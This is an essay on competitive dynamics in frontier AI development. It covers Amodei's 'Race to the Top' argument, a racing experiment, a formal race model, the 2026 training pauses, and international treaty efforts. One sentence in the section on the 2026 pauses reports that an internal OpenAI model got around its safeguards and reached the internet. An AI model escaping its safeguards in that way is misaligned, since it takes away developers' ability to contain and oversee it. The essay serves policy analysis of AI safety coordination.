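In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a careful company can do more to make AI safer by building it than by staying out. He calls the mechanism a "Race to the Top". For example, he asks new recruits who turned down other companies to tell those companies which responsible practices attracted them to Anthropic. He says the companies then become much more interested in those practices.

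Amodei concedes that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's racing causes others to race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Since Amodei accepts that a company can also set an example from second place, Mowshowitz sees little reason for it to do both.

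There is weak evidence that one developer's example can influence others. In autumn 2026, Anthropic committed on its own to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly an employee's access. According to Amodei, a White House accord has since advocated similar steps across the industry, but officials may have had their own reasons.

Amodei's argument is weak for capabilities that pay only without safeguards, whatever its merits for AI in general. Rivals are most likely to copy practices they can afford. If a careful developer builds such a capability and keeps the safeguards, customers who want speed will buy from somebody else, and rivals will learn that safeguards lose sales. If the developer drops the safeguards, it no longer sets a good example. In the earlier calculation, with a 10 per cent chance that the rival never builds, building is better than refusing only if the developer's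 involvement cuts the harm by more than 21 per cent.

### A race between strangers

The replaceability objection assumes that rivals' behaviour is fixed. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Fernández Domingos and Han studied how people respond to a competitor. They recruited 471 people online, and 340 finished. Each person played a company racing against one other company.

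In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each further round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. A winner who had chosen Unsafe risked a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. This risk rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

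Under these rules, two players who always chose Safe in a nine-round race would earn 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe would expect 61 points each if the maximum risk was 10 per cent, but only 7 if it was 90 per cent. But against a rival who always chose Safe, a player who chose Unsafe just once would win the whole prize, and could expect about 99 points even if the maximum risk was 90 per cent.

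From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time in the 10 per cent group and 56 per cent in each of the other groups. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. They had also predicted that people's taste for risk, measured by a choice among gambles, would affect how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10 per cent group after the first results surprised them.

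The study's central findings are therefore exploratory, meaning that the researchers found them by looking for patterns they hadn't registered in advance. The clearest is that players tended to match their opponent's last choice. The odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to about 70 per cent.

The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. In the fullest analysis, players who were further ahead chose Unsafe less often when both players had just chosen Safe, but this result barely reached statistical significance. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimated effect was the opposite.

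If real developers also match each other, one company's restraint or haste could spread to others. But the experiment can't show how much unsafe behaviour competition causes, because every player had a rival. It also didn't test refusal directly, because nobody could leave the race. The stakes were a few pounds, and the danger fell only on the person who took the risk, whereas an AI developer's mistakes may mostly hurt other people.

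### How much safety a lead can buy

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an earlier formal model of such races in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams compete to build a powerful AI. Each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI avoids disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e measures how much it minds losing.

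Suppose everyone knows that the leader is ahead in capability by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. It will prefer this to losing when

s − Δ > (1 − e)s, or s > Δ/e.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, and the runner-up has no reason to overtake. If the lead Δ is 0.3 and e is 0.5, safety is 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40 per cent.

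In this model, the effect of a refusal depends on who refuses. Suppose a third team is 0.1 behind the runner-up. If the leader drops out, the new leader is only 0.1 ahead, so it chooses a safety level of 0.2 and the chance of disaster doubles to 80 per cent. If the runner-up drops out instead, the leader is 0.4 ahead and the chance of disaster falls to 20 per cent.

This supports Amodei's view that a careful company should stay in front, provided it spends its lead on safety. But a lead adds little safety when safety measures slow development a lot. If each unit of safety reduced speed by ten times as much, the leader would choose a safety level of 0.06, and the chance of disaster would be 94 per cent if it stayed in the race and 98 per cent if it left. Capabilities that pay only without safeguards resemble this case, so a careful leader protects people much less by building them.

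In both the model and the experiment, people may cut safety without being reckless or misjudging the danger, because their choices depend on their rivals. But a disaster in the model is equally bad for every team, while players in the experiment risked only their own earnings.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 surveyed experts put competitive dynamics among the five most severe of 24 AI risks. On average, they estimated a 16.6 per cent chance that competition would cause a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths, within five years if companies and governments carried on as before. Assuming practical countermeasures, they put the chance at no more than 10 per cent. These estimates are opinions rather than measured frequencies, but they suggest that experts think people can do something about the race.

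### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after an internal model got around its safeguards and reached the internet. Two months later, Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Pretraining is the first main stage of building a model, in which it learns from a huge quantity of data. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from frontier work to projects such as alignment, which aims to make models behave as their developers intend.

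Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, adds that Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.

In a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay may well be expensive for Anthropic, but it probably does little to postpone dangerous AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effects in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*:

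| Restraint | What it postpones | Median postponement |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay of one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait, kept up while AI speeds up its own development | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| The same 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days for every model improvement | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |

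The pretraining delay has such a small effect partly because other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this effect. The 14-day wait matters more because it would apply to one AI model after another, but Anthropic has adopted it only as an experiment.

A short postponement can still be worthwhile if people use the time well. If 100 of the reassigned staff spent six weeks on safety, they would do more than 11 person-years of work. The benefit would come mostly from what they learned, which rivals could also use if Anthropic published it.

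Rivals have shown little sign so far of following either pause. OpenAI had resumed training before Anthropic's delay began, so the two didn't overlap. OpenAI was responding to a security failure, while Amodei says no incident prompted Anthropic's decision. On the day Amodei announced the delay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published an essay proposing shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Lotz describes the essay as a call for common rules rather than a matching delay. By early December it was too soon to tell whether any company would copy Anthropic.

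Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the industry in August to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake. He noted that AI companies had no formal agreement to slow down, so each could decide when to speed up again.

Rivals may also doubt a company's motives. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic called for an industry slowdown in June, days after it reportedly filed to sell shares to the public. A competitor who suspects a commercial motive has less reason to join in, though the timing doesn't prove the call was insincere.

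### The Geneva conference

If everyone refuses to build a capability, the objection that someone else will build it anyway no longer applies. Lifland argues that the world needs many years of slowdown to make the risks of AI very small. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary.

Governments tried to make progress on an agreement on autonomous weapons at the Geneva conference in November 2026. Austria, Brazil and five other countries wanted to start negotiating binding rules. According to the legal news site Jurist, campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. But the convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Even if each member had an independent 99 per cent chance of accepting a text, the chance that all 128 would accept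 it would be only 28 per cent.

The United States preferred voluntary rules, and Russia argued that existing law was enough. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. Members agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years, and put off deciding whether it would be binding. The UN's disarmament chief called this a "significant achievement", while campaigners complained that governments had merely delayed for another two years (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

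States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside this convention, as a group of governments did in 1997 when they agreed to ban anti-personnel landmines without the United States, Russia or China. More than 160 states eventually joined. But in 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, began to withdraw because they feared an attack. A treaty without the main military powers can change what many countries do, but its members may leave when a neighbour outside it becomes threatening.

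### Paris and Shenzhen

Less formal promises have been easier to obtain. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The signers included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. A company could keep these promises and still build a capability that pays only without safeguards.

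Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen the same month. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the two presidents had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks recorded this agreement. In China's account, which Catherine Thorbecke quotes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

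These statements could be the start of a useful rule, but people can be involved in a decision without having much control over it, as when they rush an approval. Amodei also mentions an incident hotline the White House has set up with China. It might help the two sides discuss a false alarm, but it doesn't limit what either may build.

### What inspectors can see

Countries, like companies, need a way to check one another's promises. Arms inspectors have traditionally looked for physical objects. Under a 1987 treaty, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres, so a single hidden missile of that type would have proved cheating.

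Supervised and unsupervised AI systems may be physically identical. The Russian drone that hit Zaporizhzhia had no link to an operator, so specialists could tell from the wreckage that nobody had been supervising it. But a radio link on a drone wouldn't prove that somebody was supervising it. The drone's software might wait for an operator's permission or attack without it, and its owner could change that software after the inspectors left.

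Records of human approvals would help only if inspectors could trust them, and even accurate records wouldn't show how carefully people had checked what they approved. Embedded evaluators could learn more by watching the work and testing the safeguards. A company may accept them, but an army is unlikely to let a rival's inspectors study its weapons software, because they might learn how to defeat it.

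Training a leading model is easier to detect than removing its safeguards, because training requires a huge number of chips and a lot of electricity. This is a practical reason for international agreements to restrict building as well as use. But such a restriction would be blunt, since inspectors who measure a data centre's power supply can't tell whether the model inside will write office software or attack networks. Small specialised systems might also escape notice.

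### Duties that depend on other people

Some developers may accept a duty to hold back only if their rivals also hold back. But if every developer follows this rule, they can all build the capability without breaking it, because each is waiting for another to stop.

In Fernández Domingos and Han's simplified model of their experiment, the first move matters a lot. Some of the imaginary players start with Safe and then copy whatever their opponent did in the previous round. Two of them stay Safe throughout the race, but two copiers who start with Unsafe stay Unsafe. If one of each kind meet, they take turns being Unsafe for the whole race. A useful conditional duty therefore has to include a willingness to start with Safe, at least when a developer can withstand a short period of restraint.

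In the model, starting with Safe and then copying did best only when the maximum risk was 90 per cent. At 10 per cent, players did best by always choosing Unsafe. Developers whose mistakes mostly hurt strangers are closer to the low-risk case, so goodwill alone may not keep them restrained.

*Coordinated Pausing* proposes that when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses the relevant work and other developers, once notified, do the same. They resume only after putting precautions in place and meeting agreed safety thresholds. In the voluntary version, only public pressure enforces the pause. The warning would also reveal that the capability was achievable, which could help a company that ignored the pause.

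Lifland wants developers to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the offer of an agreement is serious. If negotiations failed and China was determined to race, he would resume research, but only as fast as needed to avoid losing. Under his plan, the duty to pause therefore depends on how China responds. Amodei would slow down but not stop. He thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

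Whether a rival's behaviour can release a developer from its duty depends on why the developer has that duty. If a town asks everyone to save water in a drought, and all your neighbours fill their swimming pools, it is unfair to expect you to keep saving. But a factory isn't justified in poisoning a river because the factory upstream does, since its duty is to the people downstream, who haven't broken any agreement.

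A duty not to build capabilities that pay only without safeguards is more like the factory's duty, because it mainly protects outsiders. A rival's decision to build can still weaken the duty, either by making refusal less effective or by creating a threat that no safer defence can stop. The developer would need evidence that one of these had happened. Evidence that a rival is making money from the capability would not be enough.
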